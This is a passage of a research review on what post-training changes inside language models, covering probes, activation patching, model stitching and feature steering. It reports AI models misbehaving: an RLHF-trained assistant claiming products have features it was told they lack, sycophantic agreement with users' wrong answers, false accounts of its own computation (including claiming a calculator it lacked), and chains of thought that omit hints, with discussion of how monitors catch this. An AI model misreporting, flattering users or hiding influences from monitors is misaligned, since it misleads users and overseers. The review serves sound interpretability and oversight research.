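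Most of the strengthened features at layer 27 respond to the form of a solution: paragraph breaks, the edges of formulas, the start of a new step and arithmetic signs. The weakened features respond to the people, objects and units in a problem, or to connecting phrases. About 86% of the total strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps.

Drift would probably rise towards the output even if training changed more than the readout, so the rise is weaker evidence for a readout-only change than it looks. Small changes accumulate from layer to layer, and any change in what the model writes has to show up in the late layers, which prepare the next token. Mukherjee and colleagues found that nearly all layers had a similar share of changed weights, and experiments that swap internal states between models have also found changes in early layers.

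The dictionary at layer 27 also fails to reproduce 52 to 54% of the variation in the activations. This percentage hardly changed during training, so the dictionary didn't become much worse at describing the model. But the results would not show changes within the variation that the dictionary doesn't reproduce.

In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) argues that RLHF changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so it isn't a removable filter on a neutral core. Lin doesn't measure this, but the spread of weight changes across the layers is consistent with it. Even if a change is small and mostly stylistic, it isn't necessarily a separate, removable component.

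### Format and correct answers

Because the reward required a tag or box, Du and colleagues used three measures. Strict accuracy requires the right number in the required format. Format-blind accuracy requires only the right number. The tag rate is the share of solutions that use the format, whether or not the number is right. In one problem about DVDs, the model got the right answer, 7, before training but left out the tag, so its strict score was zero. After training it did essentially the same arithmetic and added the tag.

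To test whether the strengthened features cause this change, they added the features' directions to the starting model's activations at layer 27 (a method called steering), without training the model.

| Version | Strict accuracy | Format-blind accuracy | Tag rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.092 |
| Starting model with steering | 0.192 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.533 |

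Steering and training had much the same effect. Both made the model use the required format far more often, so many correct answers that would have been rejected for their formatting now counted. Judging by the reported confidence intervals, the test had about 120 problems. With formatting ignored, the model solved only about seven more problems with steering and four more with training. Either gain could easily be due to chance.

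Steering in random directions didn't produce the same improvement, so the choice of features matters, and so does the strength of the steering. The table shows results for the best of four strengths. At twice that strength, the model got no problems right on the strict measure.

Du and colleagues say in their abstract that steering recovers around 80% of the gain from reinforcement learning, but none of their detailed results gives that figure. Strict accuracy rose by 0.142 with steering and by 0.125 with reinforcement learning, so steering recovered about 114% of the gain. With so few problems, this difference is well within the margin of error, and it is safer to say that the two did about equally well.

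The emphasis on formatting is also less surprising given the reward and the starting model. A correct answer in the wrong format received no reward, and the starting model used the right format only 9% of the time, so learning the format was the quickest way to increase the reward.

### Whether training adds ability

Longer training improved the model's problem solving as well as its formatting. Du and colleagues noticed that progress had stalled because their schedule kept lowering the learning rate, so they trained for another 2,000 steps at a constant rate. Format-blind accuracy reached 0.408, compared with 0.300 for the starting model in the same test. Strict accuracy rose from 0.050 to 0.408, mostly because of better formatting, and the tag rate rose from 0.108 to 0.983.

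They also identified a group of features that the trained model needs for arithmetic. Removing them lowered its format-blind accuracy from 0.358 to 0.242 on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 0.208 to 0.117 on harder problems from MATH-500. Removing a group of formatting features changed accuracy by at most 0.008.

Steering did not work nearly as well with the arithmetic features. Strengthening them in the starting model recovered only about 0.06 of the gain of roughly 0.34. The trained model kept these features active while it worked through a solution, but in the starting model they faded. Training seems to have changed how the model carries out the calculation, and adding a fixed direction doesn't reproduce that change.

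The starting model may still have had the ability but used it unreliably. Du and colleagues took 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, always choosing the most probable token, got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. They then let the original model try each problem 64 times with some randomness, and it solved all 29 at least once. A correct number can come from faulty reasoning, and 64 attempts leave room for luck, but 23.5% of individual attempts were right, too many for luck alone.

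Putting a few solved examples in the prompt gives another estimate of what a model can do without training.

| Version | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning, no examples | 0.396 | 0.360 |
| Before reinforcement learning, with examples | 0.748 | 0.452 |
| After reinforcement learning, no examples | 0.760 | 0.614 |

On the easier GSM8K problems, the examples produced about 97% of the gain that training did, but on MATH-500 they produced only 36%. Better prompts might close more of the gap, but the claim that training adds little new ability describes the easy problems better than the hard ones.

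Clay and colleagues report that random rewards can improve a model's mathematics if the training prompts are narrow and the model already tends to answer correctly. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so any improvement must come from ability the model already had. With varied prompts, random rewards made models worse. However, their models did learn new behaviour from partial credit, so how much reinforcement learning can add seems to depend heavily on how informative the reward is.

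Shi and colleagues looked for unused ability outside mathematics. They took five tests and collected the questions that the base model got wrong and the model trained with reinforcement learning got right. They then selected the features that, just before the answer, were stronger in the trained model than in the base model on all five tests. This gave 50 features for Qwen3-4B and 16 for Qwen2.5-7B.

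When Shi and colleagues set these features to zero in the trained models, the models got 14 to 46% of the questions wrong. When they set the features to a high value in the base models, the base models got 13 to 56% right. On two further tests not used in the selection, the changes were between 12 and 33%. The researchers conclude that the base models already had the necessary knowledge but did not naturally use it.

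The choice of questions exaggerates both effects. The questions were selected so that the trained model starts at 100% and the base model at 0%, so anything that shuffles the answers will lower one score and raise the other. Random guessing among four options would bring the base model to 25%. PIQA, one of the further tests, has only two options, so the base model becomes right whenever it changes its answer. The largest gains are too big to be explained by guessing, but Shi and colleagues don't report the comparison with randomly chosen features that would show how much of the rest is real.

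It is also unclear what the features do. Before training, Qwen3-4B scored 20.1% on CommonsenseQA, which is about chance for questions with five options. The features might help a model retrieve knowledge, or they might just make it treat the text as a question with a list of possible answers. Either would count as bringing out existing ability, but only the second would be a superficial change.

### What carries over to preference training

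Nearly all the experiments on features and ability used models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and mathematics problems with known answers. Many also started from models that their developers had already trained as assistants. Du's "base model" is one of these, so the small drift in its features resulted from one additional round of training, not from all the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

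The argument about staying close to the starting model should also apply to RLHF in its original form, where the model also learns from its own answers, with an added KL penalty. It applies less reliably to DPO, which often uses answers that other models wrote. The contrast between Tülu 3 and Zephyr suggests that DPO can make a small or a widespread change to the weights, depending on how familiar those answers are to the model.

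RLHF plausibly strengthens formatting features too, since raters and reward models often favour headings, lists and longer answers. But Du and colleagues didn't follow a model through preference training. These experiments also don't show what happens at the scale of current flagship models, whose developers use far more reinforcement learning and alternate it with other stages.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns answers that raters can't check. In mathematics, a model that stops calculating correctly loses reward, so training favours preserving or improving the calculation. A model trained for approval can earn as much reward for a convincing mistake as for a correct answer. It might still work out the right answer and replace it in the last few layers, or it might gradually stop working it out. The text would be the same in both cases, but a probe could find the right answer only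 in the first.

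## When a model represents one thing and answers another

To test whether a model still represents a correct answer that it doesn't give, researchers choose questions whose answers they know, train a probe to read those answers from the model's activations, and compare the probe's accuracy with that of the model's output. If the accuracies differ, researchers can look for the cause by swapping parts between the versions of the model from before and after post-training.

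### Comparing a probe with an answer

The probe is usually a logistic regression, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Researchers train it on labelled examples and test it on others. They often measure the model's own answer by the probabilities of the possible answer words rather than the single word it writes. If a model gives "AI" a probability of 0.02 and "human" 0.90, the score for "AI" is log(0.02/0.90), or about −3.8.

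A model can give useless answers even when its scores are in the right order. Suppose two AI-written texts score −3 and −4 and two human texts score −6 and −7. All four scores are below the threshold of 0, so the model answers "human" every time and is right half the time. Lowering the threshold to −5 would make every answer right. If the human texts had the higher scores instead, no threshold would do better than chance.

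The measure d′ (d-prime), from the psychology of perception, describes how well the scores separate the two groups, regardless of the threshold. In a random pair of one AI text and one human text, the AI text gets the higher "AI" score 50% of the time when d′ is 0, 76% when it is 1, 92% when it is 2, and 98% when it is 3. A negative d′ means that human texts tend to get the higher score.

A probe can seem to reveal knowledge missing from a model's answers when the model's threshold for answering yes is just badly placed. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half of them did, but the model answered yes every time. A probe scored valid conclusions higher than invalid ones 96% of the time. The gap between the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no"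 was also higher for valid conclusions 89% of the time, and moving the threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without any access to the activations. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe's advantage over the output probabilities was less than one percentage point.

Villuri and colleagues also tested the more common design, in which a model writes a free answer and a probe predicts whether it is correct. Ten simple features of the visible answer predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. Before concluding that a model has information about correctness that its output doesn't show, researchers need to check whether the output alone predicts correctness just as well.

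### Judging whether a person or an AI wrote a text

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked whether post-training changes what a model represents or how it turns that representation into an answer. Six open base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and their post-trained versions, classified German texts as written by a person or an AI. Authorship suits the question because the right answer is known and the prompt contains the whole text, so a model can't fail just because it never memorised a fact.

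The texts were 300 chat messages cut to 25 words, 103 segments of local newspaper articles and 238 summaries of textbook chapters. The table gives d′ for the probes and for the answers of four of the models. In each pair of numbers, the first is for the base model and the second is for its final post-trained version, both with the same plain prompt.

| | Chat messages | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries |
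| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probes (median) | 1.35 | 2.66 | 3.70 |
| Gemma 3 12B, answers | −0.36 → −0.81 | −0.02 → 0.07 | 1.64 → 0.68 |
| Qwen3 8B, answers | −0.68 → −0.80 | −0.36 → −1.01 | 0.55 → −0.02 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B, answers | −0.23 → −0.70 | 0.07 → −0.07 | 0.43 → −0.04 |
| OLMo 2 7B, answers | −0.07 → 0.28 | −0.14 → −0.45 | −0.12 → −0.44 |

The probes separated the texts well, but most of the answers were near or below chance. Post-training lowered d′ in 14 of the 18 comparisons between a base model and its final version. The mean change across the six model families was −0.34 (95% interval −0.56 to −0.11). With three different wordings of the prompt, the mean change was −0.29, but d′ fell with all three in only eight of the 18 comparisons.

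In 23 of 36 conditions, a model gave the same one-word answer to more than 95% of the texts, so the d′ values describe the preferences behind the answers rather than frequent switches between "human" and "AI". A badly placed threshold could explain the constant answers but not a negative d′, which means that the preferences were in the wrong order.

### What the probes picked up

The probes could score highly without the models having any sophisticated concept of AI writing. A classifier that used only word frequencies matched or beat the probes, with a d′ of 1.73 on the chat messages and near-perfect results on the other two sets. Even a probe on the lists of numbers that enter the first layer, before the network has done any processing, reached 1.48 on the chat messages. Much of the information was in the vocabulary, so a network that represents words will also carry that information.

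No single "AI-written" direction worked for every kind of text either. In the Gemma and Qwen models, the probes Laubrock trained on newspaper segments ranked the chats in the wrong order, on average scoring human-written chats as more AI-like than AI-written ones (d′ of roughly −0.5). A model that applied one rule to all texts could therefore do well on news and badly on chats without using any internal feature in reverse.

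On the chats, most post-trained models treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of an AI author, but in this collection the students' messages contained more long words and adjectives than the AI messages did. Laubrock suggests that the models may have picked up an outdated stereotype of AI writing as stiff and formal, but this can't be tested with the data. Adding sixteen correctly labelled examples to the prompt improved the answers in most conditions. Even with these examples, the post-trained models did worse than their base models in all five available comparisons, so a misconception that examples can correct doesn't explain why post-training made the answers worse.

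Other researchers can't repeat the authorship tests on the same texts because the students haven't yet been asked to consent to publication, the newspaper articles are confidential, and the textbook summaries are under copyright.

### Exchanging layers between checkpoints

For three of the base models, developers had released checkpoints, or saved versions, from each stage of post-training. On the textbook summaries, OLMo 2 fell from −0.12 to −0.50 after SFT and ended at −0.44. Apertus, a Swiss open model, fell from 0.43 to −0.04 after SFT and stayed there. The damage in both models came from imitating example answers, and later training on preferences and verifiable rewards added almost nothing to it. Results for the other texts were mostly similar, though one version of OLMo 3 got worse on the chats mainly during DPO. The study is therefore poor evidence that rewarding answers people like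 impairs the judgment.

To find which layers were responsible, Laubrock used model stitching, which joins the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another. This works without an adapter because both checkpoints started from the same weights. If SFT had changed only the last steps before the answer, a stitched model should behave like whichever checkpoint supplied its upper layers.

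On the textbook summaries, the weights responsible for the decline in d′ were in the early layers. The base Apertus model, which has 32 layers, had a d′ of 0.43. Combining its first 8 layers with the SFT model's other 24 gave 0.59, while combining the SFT model's first 8 with the base model's other 24 gave −0.50. In OLMo 2, the first 6 SFT layers were enough to produce the full decline. On the chats, early base layers removed the effect of SFT, but early SFT layers alone did not produce it.

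Stitching can also create effects that neither original model shows. The −0.50 for Apertus is much worse than the SFT model's own −0.04, and replacing only the first layer of the base model raised d′ to 0.73. Laubrock found no such effects when the same stitched models judged the truth of ordinary facts. But the models did well on that task, while their authorship judgments were close to chance, and near chance a small disturbance can easily change the order of the texts.

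### Exchanging activations at chosen positions

Activation patching is more selective. Researchers run one checkpoint on a prompt, store its activations after one layer, and insert them at chosen positions while the other checkpoint processes the same prompt. In the authorship prompt, the question follows the text, so anything the model uses from the text has to reach the answer through the positions after the text. The table gives the results for Apertus on the textbook summaries, with activations exchanged after layer 16.

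| Model that receives the activations | No exchange | Exchange at the text | Exchange after the text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model, given SFT activations | 0.43 | 0.43 | −0.42 |
| SFT model, given base activations | −0.04 | −0.11 | 0.41 |

By the middle of the network, then, the checkpoints differed in what information from the text had reached the positions after it, and it didn't matter which checkpoint had processed the text itself. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern.

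Probes gave compatible results. A probe trained on a base model's activations at the text worked almost as well on the post-trained model, and vice versa, though some of these probes were already at the maximum score, which could have hidden small losses. But at the last position, where the model forms its answer, moving a probe between the two versions lowered d′ by 0.7 to 1.9 on average in the upper third of the network.

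The patching results help explain why the early layers matter. Later positions draw on the text in every layer, so a change in how the model processes a text for a particular question can start long before the last few layers. This conflicts with the part of the superficial alignment hypothesis that places the change in the final steps, although the representation of the text itself changed little in the middle and upper layers.

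In Apertus, activations at the text accounted for roughly a quarter to nearly two thirds of the difference in several of the first 12 layers, while in OLMo 2 they had no effect at any layer. Exchanging activations at positions after the text also carries over everything those positions have collected so far, so it shows where the difference is at that depth but not which earlier computation produced it.

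### Negated statements

Laubrock repeated the analysis with public data, and this time post-training improved the answers. The models judged whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Probes on the last position were perfect for every base model, but the OLMo 2 base model's answers had a d′ of only 0.80, and the Apertus base model's had −0.88. SFT raised these to 3.36 and 4.54, the highest value the test could measure. The base versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already answered well, and post-training made OLMo 3 slightly worse.

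Laubrock trained a further probe on simple statements without "not" and applied it to the negated ones. It gave the wrong order in both weak base models, apparently because it responded to whether the city and the country belong together, whatever the rest of the sentence said. After SFT, the same kind of probe gave the right order. The base models' answers may have followed the same association, but nobody checked that statement by statement.

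SFT improved the two models' handling of negation at different token positions. In OLMo 2, replacing the base model's activations for the statement with the SFT model's at layer 12 transferred 82% of the improvement. Training therefore changed how OLMo 2 represented negated statements as well as how it answered, and the base model's upper layers could evidently already use the better representation. In Apertus, the same replacement transferred at most 23%, while replacing the activations at the positions after the statement transferred 96% by layer 10.

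The training data may explain why one judgment improved and the other got worse. OLMo 2's SFT data included 2,685 requests to judge whether something was true or false, but Laubrock found none to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text. The search used fixed patterns, so it could have missed unusual wordings. Other exercises that require careful reading, such as mathematics, might have taught the models to handle "not".

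### Two thousand labelled judgments

To test the influence of training data directly, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, either alone or with 1,994 judgments about whether a human or an AI wrote a German news article. The labels were correct in one condition and random in another. In a third, they followed the stereotype that AI writing is formal, so the more formal half of both the human and the AI texts was labelled "AI". None of the articles appeared in the test sets.

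| Added judgments | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries | Chat messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| Correct labels | 2.18 | 1.39 | −0.58 |
| Random labels | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| Formal texts labelled "AI" | −0.35 | 0.32 | −0.29 |

Correct labels greatly improved the answers on newspaper and textbook texts, even though the AI texts in those test sets came from other AI systems. On the chats, the same labels made the answers worse than chance. Probes still decoded the authorship of the chats nearly as well as in the base model (1.32, compared with 1.42), so the model hadn't lost the information.

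It seems instead to have learned to use the signs of AI news writing, which indicate the wrong answer in chats. To check this, Laubrock took a news-trained probe from the original base model and scored each chat message with it. These scores correlated strongly with the answers of the models trained on correct labels (0.68) and hardly at all with those of the models trained on random labels (0.04). Word-frequency scores from the same news articles correlated less strongly with the answers (0.32). The fine-tuned models were apparently using something the base model already represented, and word counts captured only part of it.

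The experiment shows that a small amount of training can set the direction in which a model uses information it already has, but it doesn't explain the decline in the released models. Fine-tuning on the ordinary conversations alone left the answers about as good as before, whereas OLMo 2's full SFT, on about 940,000 conversations, made them worse. Laubrock's training was also shorter and updated only a small set of added weights. Someone would have to remove or add parts of the original data to find out which ones caused the decline.

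### Claims and beliefs after RLHF

SFT caused most of the changes in Laubrock's two main models, but *Machine Bullshit* studied RLHF and a more practical kind of false answer. In its Marketplace test, an assistant helps a user choose a product. Depending on the condition, the researchers told the assistant that the product had a feature the user wanted, that it lacked the feature, or nothing about the feature. They then trained Llama 3 8B for user satisfaction and compared how often it said that the product had the feature.

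| What the assistant was told | Said the feature was there, before RLHF | After RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

To see whether the model had become confused or had merely stopped reporting what it knew, they asked it about the feature again as a multiple-choice question. They treated the probability of the first token of its response as its belief. The Bullshit Index then compares beliefs with claims:

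index = 1 − |correlation between belief and claim|

The index is 0 when the model's claims always match its beliefs or always contradict them, as in systematic lying, and 1 when claims and beliefs are unrelated. RLHF raised the index by 0.285 (95% interval 0.216 to 0.355). The researchers conclude that RLHF reduced how reliably the model reports the truth more than how accurately the model represents it.

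Part of that increase could come from a lower threshold for making a claim. Suppose a model gives ten products probabilities of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95 of having a feature. If it claims the feature for the five products above 0.5, the index is 0.13. If it claims the feature for every product except the one at 0.05, the index rises to 0.48. The model's beliefs still determine every claim, but the threshold is much lower.

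The claims in the Marketplace test suggest that both things happened. The claim rates for products with and without the feature give a d′ of about 2.3 before RLHF and 1.5 after, so the model still distinguished between the two, but less well. Its threshold for telling users what they hoped to hear also fell sharply. Either change would mislead a customer, but the threshold can fall without weakening the link between the model's beliefs and its claims.

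### Whether answer probabilities measure belief

*Machine Bullshit* uses the probability of the first token in a multiple-choice response as a measure of the model's belief, and compares it with what the model claims. Laubrock, by contrast, treats almost the same probability as the model's answer and compares it with a probe. Since the first token is itself an answer in another format, any gap in *Machine Bullshit* is between two kinds of output, and the model's activations might agree with either or neither.

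Output probabilities contain much of what the network represents. In the logic test by Villuri and colleagues, these probabilities ranked the conclusions nearly as well as the probes did, especially in the larger models. But a good ranking doesn't make the values themselves meaningful. The smallest model gave "yes" a higher probability than "no" for every conclusion, including 600 false ones, and it seems wrong to infer that it believed them all.

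Laubrock's experiment with stated percentages casts more doubt on the values. Raising the stated share of AI texts in a study from 20% to 80% should raise the log-odds of "AI" by log 16, or 2.77, for every text. The base models' scores rose by only 0.18 to 1.40. The scores of five of the six post-trained models rose by 3.67 to 10.93, partly because post-trained models gave more extreme scores in general. For the post-trained Gemma 3 4B, stating the same percentages with the human share first cut the rise from 10.65 to 5.61. A score that depends so heavily on word order is a poor measure of how strongly a model believes something.

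Less direct uses of the probabilities can fail. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) tried to detect errors from how uncertain a model's token probabilities were. Most signals were at or near chance, and none of those listed scored above 0.70, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They measure general uncertainty about the next word rather than the model's judgement of a particular claim, so the result is compatible with the better performance of yes-or-no probabilities in the logic test.

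Asking the model a second question can still show that its outputs are inconsistent, whatever it represents internally. For example, it may tell a customer that a phone has 5G but choose "no" when asked in a multiple-choice question whether it does. To call either answer the model's belief, researchers need further evidence, such as an edit to the activations that changes both answers together.

### How a stated opinion redirects an answer

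Researchers have used edits of this kind to learn more about models' agreement with users, which raters often reward. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, studied science questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong when the user named a wrong option, as in "I believe the answer is (B)". For about a third of the questions that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct could clearly answer correctly on its own, at least one wrong opinion from the user led it to give a wrong answer.

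The experiment patched activations between two prompts for the same model instead of between two checkpoints. It replaced activations at the last position of the prompt with the opinion with those from the prompt without it. An effect of 0 means the replacement changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the model's preference for the right answer. For comparison, the experiment also used a prompt with no opinion in which two options had swapped letters, so the correct letter changed for a legitimate reason.

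With the exchanged letters, patching had almost no effect before layer 17, where the model starts to retrieve its answer. With the opinion, the effect began around layer 12, so the opinion had evidently reached the last position before the model retrieved an answer.

Chen and colleagues traced this to individual attention heads. Each layer has several heads, each of which moves its own information between positions. A few early heads carried the user's opinion, while later ones retrieved the answer. When the researchers patched the four strongest opinion heads, the model agreed with the user's mistake on 13.5% of questions, down from 100%. Switching off a single opinion head raised accuracy on these questions from zero to as much as 44%, and lowered accuracy on questions asked without an opinion by at most 6 points.

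Probes on the retrieval heads found the right answer when there was no user opinion, but mostly the user's wrong answer when there was one. The opinion seems to have directed the retrieval itself to the wrong option. This is evidence against the idea that a model flatters by retrieving the right answer and replacing it just before writing. Removing the opinion signal usually restored the right answer, so the model could still answer correctly. But these probes covered only what certain heads wrote at the last position, so the right answer may have been present elsewhere.

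The route was different when the user only asked "Are you sure?" without proposing an alternative. Another set of heads became important, and several of them carried the model's original, correct answer. Chen and colleagues think these heads suppress that answer. The correct answer was already written in the conversation, so a probe could detect it even if the model hadn't worked it out again.

### Agreement before and after post-training

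The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B already had most of this mechanism. Seven of the ten strongest opinion heads and nine of the ten strongest retrieval heads were the same in the base and instruction-tuned models. The average effect of patching the ten strongest retrieval heads was nearly the same in both models, at 0.117 and 0.118. For the ten opinion heads that were strongest in the tuned model, the average effect rose from 0.051 in the base model to 0.116 in the tuned one.

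Post-training therefore left the retrieval of answers nearly unchanged but strengthened the parts of the model that bring in someone else's opinion. This would fit a reward for agreement, although the comparison covers all of Meta's post-training and can't separate the effect of preference training from that of SFT.

The doubling is probably an overestimate, because Chen and colleagues picked the heads that were strongest in the tuned model, which favours heads whose measured effect happened to be high there. Across all the early heads, effects were about a third larger in the tuned model than in the base model. The prompts also differed, because the tuned model used its chat format and the base model used plain text. For this comparison, the stated opinion was just "The answer is (B)", with no mention of a user, because "I" has no fixed meaning for a base model. Only this one pair of models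 has been compared, so it isn't known how common the pattern is.

### Decodable information and its use

A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use in its answer. Laubrock found an apparent example with 1,600 hotel reviews, half written by guests and half by paid writers who had never stayed at the hotels. Probes separated the two kinds well (d′ between 2.5 and 3.0), but the models' answers were mostly close to chance both before and after post-training. In the two models tested, moving the activations along the direction that separated genuine from fake reviews changed the answers no more than moving them in control directions. The test could miss a weak influence, but there was no sign that the answers depended on the information the probes detected.

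This is why the patching results are stronger evidence than the probe scores. Swapping activations after the text restored Apertus's ability to judge authorship, and removing a user's opinion from a few heads restored most of Llama's correct answers. In both cases, the wrong answer did not prove that the model had lost the information it needed.

Post-training can also remove some information, at least from certain positions. In four of the six model families, probes at the last position decoded authorship less well after post-training on at least one set of texts, even though the information was still there at the text itself. Whether researchers find that a model "still knows" something can therefore depend on which positions and layers they examine.

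## Whether a model's explanations match its computation

Researchers can check a model's explanation of an answer against the computation they find inside the network. Addition is a convenient test case because there are only a few possible methods, and they are easy to tell apart.

### Adding 36 and 59

Researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. They approximated the network with interpretable features and graphed how those features influenced each other in producing the answer. To find out what each feature responds to, they recorded its activity on 10,000 sums, one for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99.

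For 36 + 59, the graph has two parallel paths. One works with approximate sizes. Features for adding something near 57 feed into one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which activates a feature for a sum near 92. The other path uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, which activate a feature for sums that end in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. Any estimate between 90 and 100 would have led to the same sum.

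When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it answered that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method schools teach. But the graph for that conversation contained the same size and last-digit features as before.

Such graphs leave out part of the computation, including changes in attention patterns, so they can't completely rule out that the network also carries a 1 somewhere. The evidence that the last-digit features matter is stronger. The feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 also activates in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year. Volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

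### A false explanation without an intent to mislead

The model learned to add and to explain addition from different examples. During pretraining, any internal method, however strange, lowered the loss if it improved the model's prediction of the next token in a sum. The model learned to explain addition by predicting people's written explanations, which describe carrying, and the training objective never compares those explanations with the method the model uses to add.

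The model can therefore give a false account of its method without hiding the real one. It may have no information about the real method that it can put into words. Post-training is unlikely to help, because a rater would presumably prefer the familiar explanation, which is valid arithmetic, to an accurate one about sums near 92.

People also misdescribe their own mental processes. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues compare the addition result with visual illusions that affect what people report seeing but not necessarily how they move.

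The explanation about carrying is readable but apparently doesn't describe the model's computation, and it is useful for only some predictions. Someone who believed it would correctly expect the model to get similar sums right. They would also expect an occasional forgotten carry, which gives 85, but would be surprised by 105, which a bad size estimate could also produce. They might expect the model to add twenty-digit numbers just as reliably, since carrying works for numbers of any length.

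A model's written reasoning doesn't always match its computation. The same researchers found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku needed the square root of 0.64, it worked it out from the square root of 64, as it said it did. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly, it claimed to have used a calculator, but it had none, and the graph suggests that it guessed. When a user suggested an answer to a problem with the same cosine, the model adjusted its steps to arrive at that answer.

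A model's statements about its own knowledge can be partly true. When asked for a paper by a little-known researcher, the model replied that it couldn't confidently name one. This reply partly reflected the model's internal state, because features for unfamiliar names had contributed to it. But when asked about the well-known researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. Some of the features that signal a known answer were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name. Whether the model says it can't name a paper seems to depend partly on whether it knows the person, which is an imperfect guide to whether it knows the paper.

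### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Tracing a computation takes a lot of work, so researchers often use a simpler test. When a hint in the prompt changes a model's answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. If it doesn't, the explanation has left out a cause. OpenAI based its intervention tests partly on earlier studies of this kind, including *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). An influence missing from the chain of thought may still appear in the final answer, as with GPT-6 Astra and the patient's opinion.

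When a model leaves a hint out of its reasoning, the rest of the reasoning can still be useful. Choosing the option that a professor supposedly favours takes so little work that the model doesn't need to write anything down, but it does need to write down the steps of a long calculation. OpenAI argues that reinforcement learning searches for the chains of thought that best help the model earn its reward, so they should contain thinking that helps it reach the answer. This is a reason to expect a chain of thought to include the steps the model needs, but not everything that influenced the answer.

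The reasoning can also reveal a hint's influence without mentioning the hint. Suppose a hint changes 40 of 100 answers, and the reasoning mentions it in 12 of those 40 cases, a disclosure rate of 30%. In another 20, the reasoning never mentions the hint but dismisses every other option without checking it. A monitor that looked for both signs could identify 32 of the 40 affected answers. If the model instead mentioned the hint in all 100 cases, the disclosure rate would be 100%, but the mentions wouldn't show which answers the hint had changed.

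Model size may also matter. OpenAI trained models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of 100. At the same level of ability, a smaller model that reasoned for longer was generally easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly, possibly because a larger network can do more computation in its activations for each token. However, OpenAI trained each model only once, and one clearly departed from the trend.

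### Finding what a model can put into words

Experiments with hints test one influence at a time. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) tried to identify everything in a model's internal state that the model could report. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used the Jacobian lens, the method that revealed *Texas* at the position of "Dallas" in a small Gemma model.

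The lens measures the effect of small changes. If the activations h at a middle layer changed slightly, the activations at the final layer would change too, both at the same position and at later ones. The researchers calculated these effects for 1,000 texts and averaged them, which gave one matrix J for each layer. The readout is then

word scores = final step(J × h)

where the final step is the model's usual conversion of activations into word probabilities.

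The averaging is essential because it removes effects specific to one text. In a question about how many legs a spider has, a representation of "spider" makes the model more likely to write "8". Across 1,000 varied texts, that effect should mostly average out, leaving the general tendency to write "spider" at some point. The lens therefore finds words that the model is disposed to write in a suitable context, even if it never writes them in the current text.

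Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction in the activations, and about 25 of these directions are typically active at once. "J-space" is the researchers' name for the set of states that a few of these directions can form. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in activations. Its contents are meaningful from just over a third of the way through the network until shortly before the end, where the lens mostly shows the next word.

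The 25 directions usually represent far fewer than 25 separate ideas. When the model read a list of unrelated words, the readout contained only about six of the words read so far at any one time.

### Swapping one thought for another

To test whether the J-space affects what the model reports, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed *Soccer* just before the model answered "Soccer". When they replaced the soccer direction with the rugby direction, the model answered "Rugby".

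The method partly guarantees this success, since the lens selects directions for their effect on words. More surprisingly, the same directions also represent intermediate steps that the model never writes. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model represented *spider* and answered 8. When the researchers replaced *spider* with *ant* in the model's representation, it answered 6. Across 50 such questions, these swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

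A concept's representation is much larger than its J-space part, so the effect could just as easily come from the rest. To check, the researchers measured each concept's representation without the lens, split it into parts inside and outside the J-space, and swapped each part separately. They also swapped the outside part while holding the relevant J-space directions at their original values.

| What the researchers swapped | Named item: new item among the top five outputs | Two-step question: new answer ranked first |
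| --- | --- | --- |
| Word directions from the lens | 88% | 60% |
| Part inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Part outside the J-space | 5% | 28% |
| Part outside, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The inside part made up 6 to 7% of the variation in the first test and 10 to 15% in the second, but it had most of the effect. In the first test, the researchers scaled both parts to the same size, which favours the inside part because it is naturally smaller. Even so, the last row suggests that most of the outside part's effect also depends on the J-space.

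The method fails fairly often. In a test with 16 kinds of question, such as a country's capital or language, the same kind of swap put the right new answer first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and badly for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or its representation of them may not match the directions for the number words.

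### What happens outside the J-space

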